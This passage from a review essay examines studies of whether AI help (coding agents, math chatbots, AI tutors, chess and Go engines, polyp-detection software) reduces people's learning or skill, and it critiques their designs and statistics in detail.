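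*Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on the design of coding agents, argues that developers used to learn while solving problems, because they had to search for answers, compare solutions and write a fix they could justify. When an agent solves the problem, they miss that learning. The argument is plausible, but it relies partly on the Trio trial and adds little independent evidence.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files on request. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their code without looking at the full program, then added features to the game with only the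 chatbot to help.

The agent users built games that met more of the requirements, but they understood their code less well (d above 0.80). When shown two pieces of code that did the same thing, they identified their own 59 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 96 percent for the chatbot users. They were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for (63 percent against 86 percent). The two groups were about equally good at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game (74 and 75 percent). Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how their game behaved without knowing the code.

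The two groups did not differ reliably when they added features. Agent users started from better code but understood it less, and these effects seem to have cancelled out. An employer who looked only at this second task would not have noticed the weaker understanding. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the agent users learned less than they would have without it.

It also doesn't support the idea that asking AI to debug is the worst way to use it. The five agent users who reported faults for the agent to fix averaged 69 percent on the questions about their code, while the 25 who copied the requirements into their requests averaged 65 percent. But five people are too few to settle the matter, and some of them were also among the 25.

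Many of the students preferred the agent even though they recognised they understood less. One asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the program. The answer depends partly on whether people need the skill to check an agent's work.

### Developers at work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This suggests that developers still practise planning but get less practice at writing and repairing code, although session records cannot show whether either skill changed.

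If agents made developers careless, their everyday work might show it. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers on 103 software projects before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers on projects without agent activity. Those who worked with agents put as much effort into coding as before and tested slightly more. Their descriptions of proposed changes became 77 percent longer, though agents may have written some of that text.

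These developers also began to review code faster, in less detail and more leniently. But reviews changed in the same way on the projects without agents, so Awan attributed the change to wider trends in software development. Those trends could include the use of AI tools that leave no trace in a project's records. The study measured what developers did, not what they could do unaided, so they could have lost skill without any change in these figures.

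None of these studies tested people's unaided skill after they had worked with an agent that ran and repaired its own code. A long trial would be difficult to run, because some developers would have to give up their agents. METR (2026), which studies AI capabilities, met a milder form of this problem in a study of working speed that began in August 2025. METR chose at random which tasks the 57 developers could use AI for. As agents became more popular, METR found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study. In a trial of skill, developers might have to give up AI for months, and those willing to do so may be the ones who rely on it least.

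## Mathematics practice with a chatbot

Schools can run trials that would be hard to run with professional programmers, because a teacher can decide which tools a class uses and then set an exam without them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They found that a chatbot raised students' marks while they were using it and lowered them afterwards.

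### A chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

The trial ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes, from ninth to eleventh grade. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to take the practice seriously, but also to copy right answers.

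The school had already put most students into classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Students in the control group had their textbook and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with much longer instructions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes each chatbot's instructions for one problem, finding the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and a request to help the student solve it. For GPT Tutor, teachers added the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it and the mistakes students were likely to make, such as reading the slope straight off the equation as 2 when it is 2/3. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the student's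 own work first, point out and explain any mistakes, and never give the full solution.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two chatbots are adjusted for students' earlier grades and a few other differences. Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice and 17 percent lower on the exam. The exam gap is about 5 points out of 100, a small effect (d of about 0.2). A simpler comparison, which Bastani and colleagues had preregistered, gave a gap of 3.5 points. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial did not measure how long the loss lasted.

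GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, yet its users did no better on the exam than students who had only a textbook. This is some evidence against the idea that students mainly need more feedback on their errors. GPT Tutor told students whether an answer was right and what was wrong with it, and they used this feedback. By the fourth session, they most often opened a conversation with it by proposing an answer. Perhaps its hints did so much of the solving that they cancelled out what students gained from the corrections.

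### Wrong answers from the chatbot

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 percent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 percent of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8 percent. GPT Base users might therefore have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it, which would be what Greengrass calls mis-skilling.

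To test this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems that it usually got right. Students using GPT Base did worse in practice on the problems it often got wrong, but not reliably worse on the matching exam problems. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. The researchers concluded that students were mostly copying answers without trying to understand them. The chat records support this, since students usually began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer.

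The chatbot's mistakes may have mattered more than this conclusion suggests. The researchers' estimates attribute about 2 of the 5 points lost on the exam to GPT Base's errors, given its average error rates, though this part is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates also imply that on problems GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, close to GPT Tutor's 34. GPT Tutor's advantage during practice may therefore have come mainly from the solutions that teachers gave it.

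The two chatbots differed in how accurate they were and how readily they gave away answers, so the trial cannot show which difference protected the exam scores. Testing a chatbot that gave answers freely and always got them right would help settle this.

### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better than the control group, although they had not. Students also said how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base users offered about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor users offered almost four minutes more.

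In the Trio trial, programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the control group rated theirs, possibly because they had just taken a difficult quiz. The Turkish students had also just taken an exam, so taking a test does not always correct people's impressions of how much they have learned. A student who finds an exam hard can't tell whether it would have been easier after practising alone.

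### Fractions with and without GPT-5

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults in the United States. They used a chatbot that was almost always right because they gave it the solution to every problem.

In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems that grew harder, with later ones such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12 problems, about half the people had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and they had to do the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on right answers.

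Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, so people in the control group saw their own attempts corrected. People who copied the assistant's answer were marked right, so they never found out whether they could have solved the problem or where they would have gone wrong.

The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows what people did with the last three problems in each experiment. The final column is 100 percent minus the other two.

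| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2: fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to limit the study to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept many people who were bad at fractions.

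This could explain the whole gap. If the researchers had also excluded 26 percent of the AI group, and the extra people they removed had solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 75 percent of those problems, as many as the control group. This assumption is extreme, but the true effect could be far smaller than the 17 points in the table.

In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers kept those who solved at least one. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 12 percent with AI and 13 percent without. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions to the three opening problems and disappeared before the final test. The gap shrank to 6 points (d = −0.20, p = 0.019), about the same size as GPT Base's effect in Turkey. The difference in skipping could have been due to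 chance.

The third experiment, which had a similar design but only 168 people in the final analysis, found a larger effect (d = −0.42). Fan gave that figure for the trials as a whole, but the second experiment, with 585 people, suggests the effect on fractions was only half as large.

### People who asked for hints

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

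| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved on the final test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, who solved 77 percent, and people who asked for answers did worse. The programmers learning Trio showed a similar pattern. In both studies, people chose how to use the assistant, which weakens the comparison.

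People who ignored the assistant (last row) practised in almost the same way as the control group, yet scored 12 points higher on the final problems. The assistant can't have caused this, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences could account for the whole 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

Liu and colleagues argue against this explanation because the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. But there were only three opening problems, and they were much easier than the final ones. Someone who can work out 5/6 − 1/3 may still be unable to solve a three-step problem.

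Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to get either hints or answers. The Turkish trial came close, but its two chatbots also differed in accuracy.

### Lost feedback, lost practice or lost persistence

A person who copies an answer misses the correction that might have followed a mistake. They also miss the practice of working the problem out, and they may become less willing to keep trying on the next one. Any of these could lower scores on the final test.

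Liu and colleagues stress persistence. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and tiring by comparison, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they are capable of, but they did not measure either directly. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The control group lost a sidebar, but this was a poor match for losing the assistant because the sidebar contained only solutions they had already seen.

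Skipping can explain only part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 3 percent more of the problems than the control group and solved 6 percent fewer. Even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, half of the gap would remain. By the same calculation, almost half of it would remain in the other two experiments. However, people can also give up by typing a careless answer, which appears in the table as a mistake.

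Lack of practice probably explains some of the remainder. Most of the participants, all adults, had presumably learned fractions at school, and a few minutes with a chatbot can hardly have made them forget. In the second experiment, the control group did about as well on the hard problems at the end as on the easy ones at the start, so the practice in between had probably refreshed their memory. People who had asked for answers had done little arithmetic of their own before the hard problems, and they scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start.

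Lost feedback could also have contributed. A third group that solved every problem alone but never saw the solutions would help separate the effect of lost feedback from that of lost practice. Missing corrections would be the likely cause if that group did as badly as the AI users, but would matter little if it did as well as the control group.

The control group in Turkey provides a rough version of this test. Those students practised with only a textbook and notes, so they received few corrections, yet they did better on the exam than the students with GPT Base. This suggests that working through a problem can teach something even when nobody marks the answer.

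### Logic puzzles with the same feedback for everyone

In the logic-puzzle trial described earlier, Wu and colleagues gave everyone the same feedback whether or not they had AI. After a first attempt at putting six objects in order, people learned how many were in the right place. They could try once more before seeing the correct order. Someone who asked the assistant for help missed a chance to get one position wrong, but still received feedback on the rest of the puzzle.

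If AI help does harm mainly by depriving people of feedback, it should have done little harm here, and the results roughly fit that. In the last period, when nobody had help, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. However, those who had been able to get help most easily took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. They may have been slower because they had done less of the reasoning themselves.

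Wu and colleagues also estimated how each person's ability had changed, from their speed and accuracy before and after the middle period. Their model has this form:

change in ability = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × share of time spent working alone

Starting ability and time alone are measured relative to the average participant, so the first number is the improvement of someone who is average in both. The second means that people who started out weaker improved more. The third means that people improved more if they spent more of their time reasoning before asking for help, or never asked. An extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5 percent better accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers. When the researchers replaced time alone with the number of requests for help, they found no relationship with improvement.

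This suggests that people can ask for help often without learning less, as long as they think about the problem first. But the evidence is thin, because the 95 percent interval for the third number (0.002 to 0.246) barely excludes zero, and people chose when to ask.

In an earlier experiment with 132 people, Wu, Yao and colleagues varied how much the assistant revealed (*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, 2026). People could ask it once per puzzle. It showed one group the position of one object and another group the positions of three.

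People who had been shown three positions did about as well afterwards as people without AI, while people who had been shown only one did slightly worse (p = 0.08). If help harms learning by doing people's work for them, three positions should have done more harm than one. The researchers suggest that a single position, which sometimes only repeated a clue, interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, but it illustrates why simply giving less help may not solve the assistance dilemma.

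The 24 people who used AI on more than 40 percent of the puzzles did worse afterwards than people who had started at the same level and never used it. They placed 4.2 objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the people who never used AI placed 5.0 and took 78 seconds. Lighter users did about as well as similar people who had not used AI. Matching people on their first few puzzles makes this comparison fairer, but it can't account for people who started well and then got stuck, who would have had good reason to ask for help.

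Some people also seem to have overestimated what they had learned. Among those who could see three positions, the weaker solvers agreed more strongly than the stronger ones that they had "found a strategy" (4.37 against 4.04), although they performed much worse. Without AI, weaker and stronger solvers gave similar ratings. Wu and colleagues think informative help may have inflated the weaker solvers' confidence. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the ratings from Turkey, where GPT Tutor's users overestimated their exam results.

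### A test 45 days later

All of these tests took place within minutes of the practice. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days before testing students, though not on mathematics. In this trial, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the others could use search engines, books and articles but no AI.

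The 85 students who came back took a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right, and the others got 68.5 percent (d = 0.68). The effect was much larger than in the Turkish trial or Liu's second experiment.

Much of the 11-point gap may be due to the ChatGPT group studying less. They spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing, while the others spent 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap fell to 6.5 points. The adjustment is rough, because students can do very different amounts of thinking in the same hour. A lack of feedback on errors is a less likely explanation, since students who prepared a talk from books had nobody to correct them either.

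The test was also an odd measure of retention. Each student had prepared one topic, but the questions covered all the topics, so most were about topics the student had not prepared. Students may have learned about some of these from classmates' talks. Barcaui concluded that the ChatGPT group had forgotten faster, but the students took no test right after their talks, so that group may have learned less in the first place.

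### AI tutors in ordinary lessons

In these experiments, AI mostly replaced work that people would have done themselves. It can also give students explanations and corrections they would not otherwise get, especially where teachers are scarce. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of this use in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes.

Half of the classes used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Students were mainly seeking answers in only 5 percent of conversations.

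On a test that an outside organisation wrote and ran, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in ordinary lessons. Google compares this to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, and by the same conversion the lower end would equal only about two months of progress.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a student who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. The weaker students may have had more mistakes to learn from, but they may also have found it harder to read Gemini's messages or explain where they were stuck.

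The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from AI. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes worked in pairs on devices and followed the new lesson plan. Google itself describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

An AI tutor in Tennessee had much less effect, apparently because students hardly used it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools over two years. Randomly chosen students spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. They could also consult its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach them without giving answers.

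These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that this is about what Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor. Khan Academy's exercises already show students whether an answer is right, so Khanmigo mainly added the chance to discuss a mistake, which few students took. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* reported that students largely ignored the chatbot, asked it about other things or tried to get it to give them the answers.

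Khanmigo can be used as a tutor, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. The students in Sierra Leone had less opportunity to ignore their chatbot because the teacher built the lesson around it and wrote the questions that started each conversation.

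## Chess training with computer help

Chess players have practised with computers since the 1970s, and today's chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human. A player can ask an engine for the best move during a practice game, or finish the game alone and then ask which moves were mistakes. The engine does much the same calculation in both cases, but only a player who asks afterwards makes the mistakes and finds out how they affected the game.

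### A button that revealed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied help during practice chess games in a 12-week experiment, which Poulidis describes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. The two Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial. Glessmer (2026) summarizes the researchers' paper in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* and reports that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. Participants received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

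The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the practice games, which worked like this:

1. The player faced an engine set to roughly the player's own level.
2. When a position offered an important opportunity, an alert told the player that there was a best move, without revealing it.
3. The player chose a move.
4. The program confirmed that the player had found the best move, or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered.

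Everyone received these alerts, which are a kind of prompt, and then saw the corrections. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move and the idea behind it.

Players without the button improved by 64 percent, and players with it by 30 percent. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training. Neither INSEAD Knowledge nor Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* gives the measure behind the percentages, so the effect is hard to compare with those in other trials.

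In the practice games, the players with the button did better at first. The others kept improving and eventually caught up, even though they couldn't look up moves.

Players with the button used it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth, or once every three or four moves. Unlike the Turkish students, who didn't realise that GPT Base had harmed their learning, these players knew they were relying on help too much. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of the group picked no tips at all, more than chose any other option.

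They also played 24 percent fewer training games than the other group. Many said that using the button made training less rewarding and gave them less of a sense of achievement. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that difference would reduce a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent, explaining less than half of the gap between the groups. The true share is probably smaller, because extra practice usually brings less and less improvement.

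Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. Even training with the button may therefore be better than no extra training, although people who sign up for a 12-week programme are probably keener than those who don't.

### Why help cost most on positions within reach

According to INSEAD Knowledge, the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult for the player but solvable. Asking about trivial positions, or ones far beyond the player's ability, had little effect on learning.

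Suppose a player meets three positions. In the first, the opponent has left a queen undefended. The player would take it without help, so revealing the move would prevent no mistake and save very little thought. In the second, a sequence of three moves wins a knight. The player might find it, or might miss it and then see where the calculation went wrong. In the third, the best move is a quiet pawn advance whose benefit appears fifteen moves later. The player would almost certainly miss it, and might not understand it even after an explanation. The table illustrates these cases with invented numbers.

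| Position | Chance of missing the best move | Chance of understanding the correction | Chance of learning from a corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended queen | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Three-move sequence | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Quiet pawn advance | 98% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It doesn't include what players learn by finding a move themselves. Including that would also favour the middle row, because finding the sequence takes effort.

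The researchers' evidence on the difficulty of positions is weaker than their comparison of the two groups, because they randomly chose who had the help button but players chose when to press it. A player who asks for help with a position they could solve may be tired or bored, and might have learned less from it even without help.

### Computers as opponents

An engine can also serve as an opponent, giving feedback through its replies, since a player who leaves a piece undefended soon loses it. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied what happened when players first had access to such opponents. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until 1989. The study compared players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000, using records of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

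They measured skill mainly by Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when a player loses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the world champion's is close to 2,900. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

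Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average. By the formula, that small gain would lift a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516. The average includes everyone in the region, whether or not they used a chess computer, so the gain among those who trained with one was probably larger.

The timing supports the view that access to chess computers helped players improve. Ratings in the two regions followed the same trend before 1977, Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. But much else changed for Soviet players when the Iron Curtain fell, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific evidence. They found that access mainly helped players who were weaker than the best machine on sale that year. It also helped more in countries with few chess events, where people had fewer chances to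 play against humans. For those players, the computer probably supplied feedback they would otherwise have lacked.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) similarly notes that a chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves the player's own training intact. Contests also ban computers, so players still have to perform without them.

But when an opponent blundered, the chance of winning rose less for players with access to chess computers than for those without. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't get tired and make careless mistakes as people do, so players who trained with them had less practice at exploiting such mistakes. They couldn't test this directly because they had no records of how individuals trained. If they are right, practising with a reliable machine can make people better at choosing their own moves but worse at exploiting other people's errors, which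 matters for oversight.

### Reviewing a game afterwards

On Lichess, a free chess website, players can have the chess engine Stockfish review a finished game. It shows how much each move helped or hurt and what the best move would have been. Stockfish has a rating of 3,641, so Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 would be expected to score about 12 points in 1,000 games against it.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, analysed 403,010 Lichess games by 52,251 people. Lichess records whether someone requested a review but not who, so they used only games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly made the request. Players were about twice as likely to review a win (21 percent) as a loss (11 percent). Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses.

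Overall, players who had reviewed more games did not go on to play more accurately. But each reviewed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in accuracy, which Lichess scores out of 100, and each reviewed win with a 0.05-point decrease. These differences are tiny. Ten reviewed losses would correspond to an increase of half a point, compared with a standard deviation of 6.5 points in accuracy scores.

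Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, an earlier version of the paper, took this pattern to mean that reviewing losses improves play and reviewing wins harms it. In the later version, both effects disappeared once the researchers adjusted for motivation. They concluded that more motivated players review more of their losses and would have improved just as much without reviewing them.

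This conclusion depends on an indirect adjustment. Riedl and Bogert had no measure of motivation, so they looked for factors that would affect whether people used the reviews but not how well they played. They chose whether a player had ever used the feature before and how many games other people reviewed that day, which would drop if the feature stopped working. The first is doubtful, because motivated players probably discover the feature sooner. Their results table also marks the adjusted effects as highly significant even though they round to zero, so it may contain a mistake. The study gives good reason to distrust the simple link between reviewing losses and improving, but it doesn't establish that reviews are useless.

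It also found that strong players gained more per review than weak ones, which would widen the gap between them, although that estimate includes the effects of motivation. Gaessler and Piezunka, however, had found that chess computers helped weaker players most. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, likewise inferred from tournament results that lower-rated players had gained more from technology since the pandemic. The findings may conflict because playing against a computer forces people to respond to its moves, while learning from a review depends on their willingness to study it.

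Riedl and Bogert have better causal evidence on the variety of chess openings. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after 24 website updates that concerned the review feature, but rose by 0.19 after 18 other updates. Players had little control over when the updates came, so motivation is an unlikely explanation. Thousands of people taking corrections from the same engine may come to play more alike.

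### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which computers had long been weaker than professionals. Other programs of superhuman strength followed in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether human professionals then got better. They had a program called KataGo assess 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Each move received this score:

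quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52 percent, the professional scored 97.

Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply, by about 0.6 points for most moves and 1.1 points for novel ones. A novel move is the first in a game to depart from every earlier game on record. Novel moves had previously scored 0.6 points below the rest, and afterwards only 0.1 below. These amounts are small for a single move, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

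The professionals probably learned something more general, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues left out the 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, which memorised openings can't explain, because by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that no one in the records had met before.

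This before-and-after comparison had no control group of professionals without the programs. The sudden change after decades of stability makes the programs a likely cause, but the records don't show how anyone used them. Players may have checked their own games or watched the programs play each other. Some may also have worked harder. Lee said that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

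Evidence from chess has the same weakness. *Computers and chess masters* (2024) found that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and again in the late 2010s, when engines began to use deep neural networks.

### Does it help to try first?

In the chess-club experiment, both groups saw best moves with explanations, but only players with the button could see them before choosing a move of their own. The result is consistent with people learning more from a correction after trying for themselves, as in the memory experiments that Metcalfe and co-authors summarised. Differences in motivation probably don't explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the button at random.

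However, the button changed more than when players saw the best moves. It also revealed moves in positions where the other group got no feedback, and its users played fewer games. A stricter test would show everyone the same best moves in the same positions and vary only whether they saw each one before or after choosing their own.

Trying before getting computer help does not guarantee learning. Lichess players make all their own moves before reviewing a finished game, yet reviewing brought no clear benefit on average. Many of the reviewed games were wins, which probably contained fewer serious mistakes. Players can also click through a review without working out why a move was bad, and Riedl and Bogert could not measure how closely people studied the reviews.

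People can sometimes learn without trying the task themselves first, as those who learned from AI-revised cover letters did. But a lesson had told them what to look for, whereas a chess player who sees only the best move may not know what made it hard to find.

The button did less harm to more motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Being a stronger player did not reduce the harm.

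Poulidis recommends alerts that point out an important decision without giving the answer. Everyone in the experiment received these alerts, so it can't show whether they helped. Knowledge at Wharton suggests limiting the number of requests for help or making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint. The experiment tested neither. Some players would use the 30 seconds to look for the move, but others might just wait.

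## Polyp detection with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, which are polyps (growths on the lining) that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use software that draws a box around anything on the screen that resembles a polyp. Many of the doctors who use it learned to find polyps long before it existed, so researchers can study whether they lose that skill after they start using it.

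### What the box tells the doctor

The usual measure of polyp detection is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7 percent with AI software and 36.7 percent without it. But many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths.

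A doctor can miss a polyp because it is hidden behind a fold or because it appears on the screen and the doctor doesn't recognise it. AI software can help only with recognition. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas.

Like a flag, the box is visible and leaves the decision to the doctor. However, a flag marks a mistake that someone has already made, and the box often appears before the doctor has had time to make one. Doctors who notice a polyp and its box together can't tell whether they would have found the polyp without the box. In this respect the box resembles the button that showed chess players the best move before they had chosen their own, except that the box appears without the doctor asking for it.

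The box sometimes acts as an error signal, for instance when it appears on a spot the doctor has just looked at and passed over. Doctors without the software rarely get such signals, because they usually learn of a missed polyp only if it turns up at a later examination or becomes a cancer. The software therefore takes away little feedback and may even add some. If it harms doctors' skill, the more likely reason is that it does part of the searching for them, which is a form of substitution.

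### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well doctors did without the software before and after its introduction, using 795 colonoscopies from the three months before and 648 unaided ones from the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

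The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) before the software was introduced to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 0.73 times what they had been before the software. After adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues put this odds ratio at 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

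The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. The fall therefore seems to have been in less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

The results also varied a good deal between centres. The later figures for each centre in this table follow from the study's totals.

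| Centre | Before the software | Afterwards, without its help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Much of the fall came from Centre 3. Without it, the detection rate would have fallen from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, which could be due to chance (p of about 0.09 by a simple test). The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The same few doctors may account for both patterns.

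### What else changed that winter

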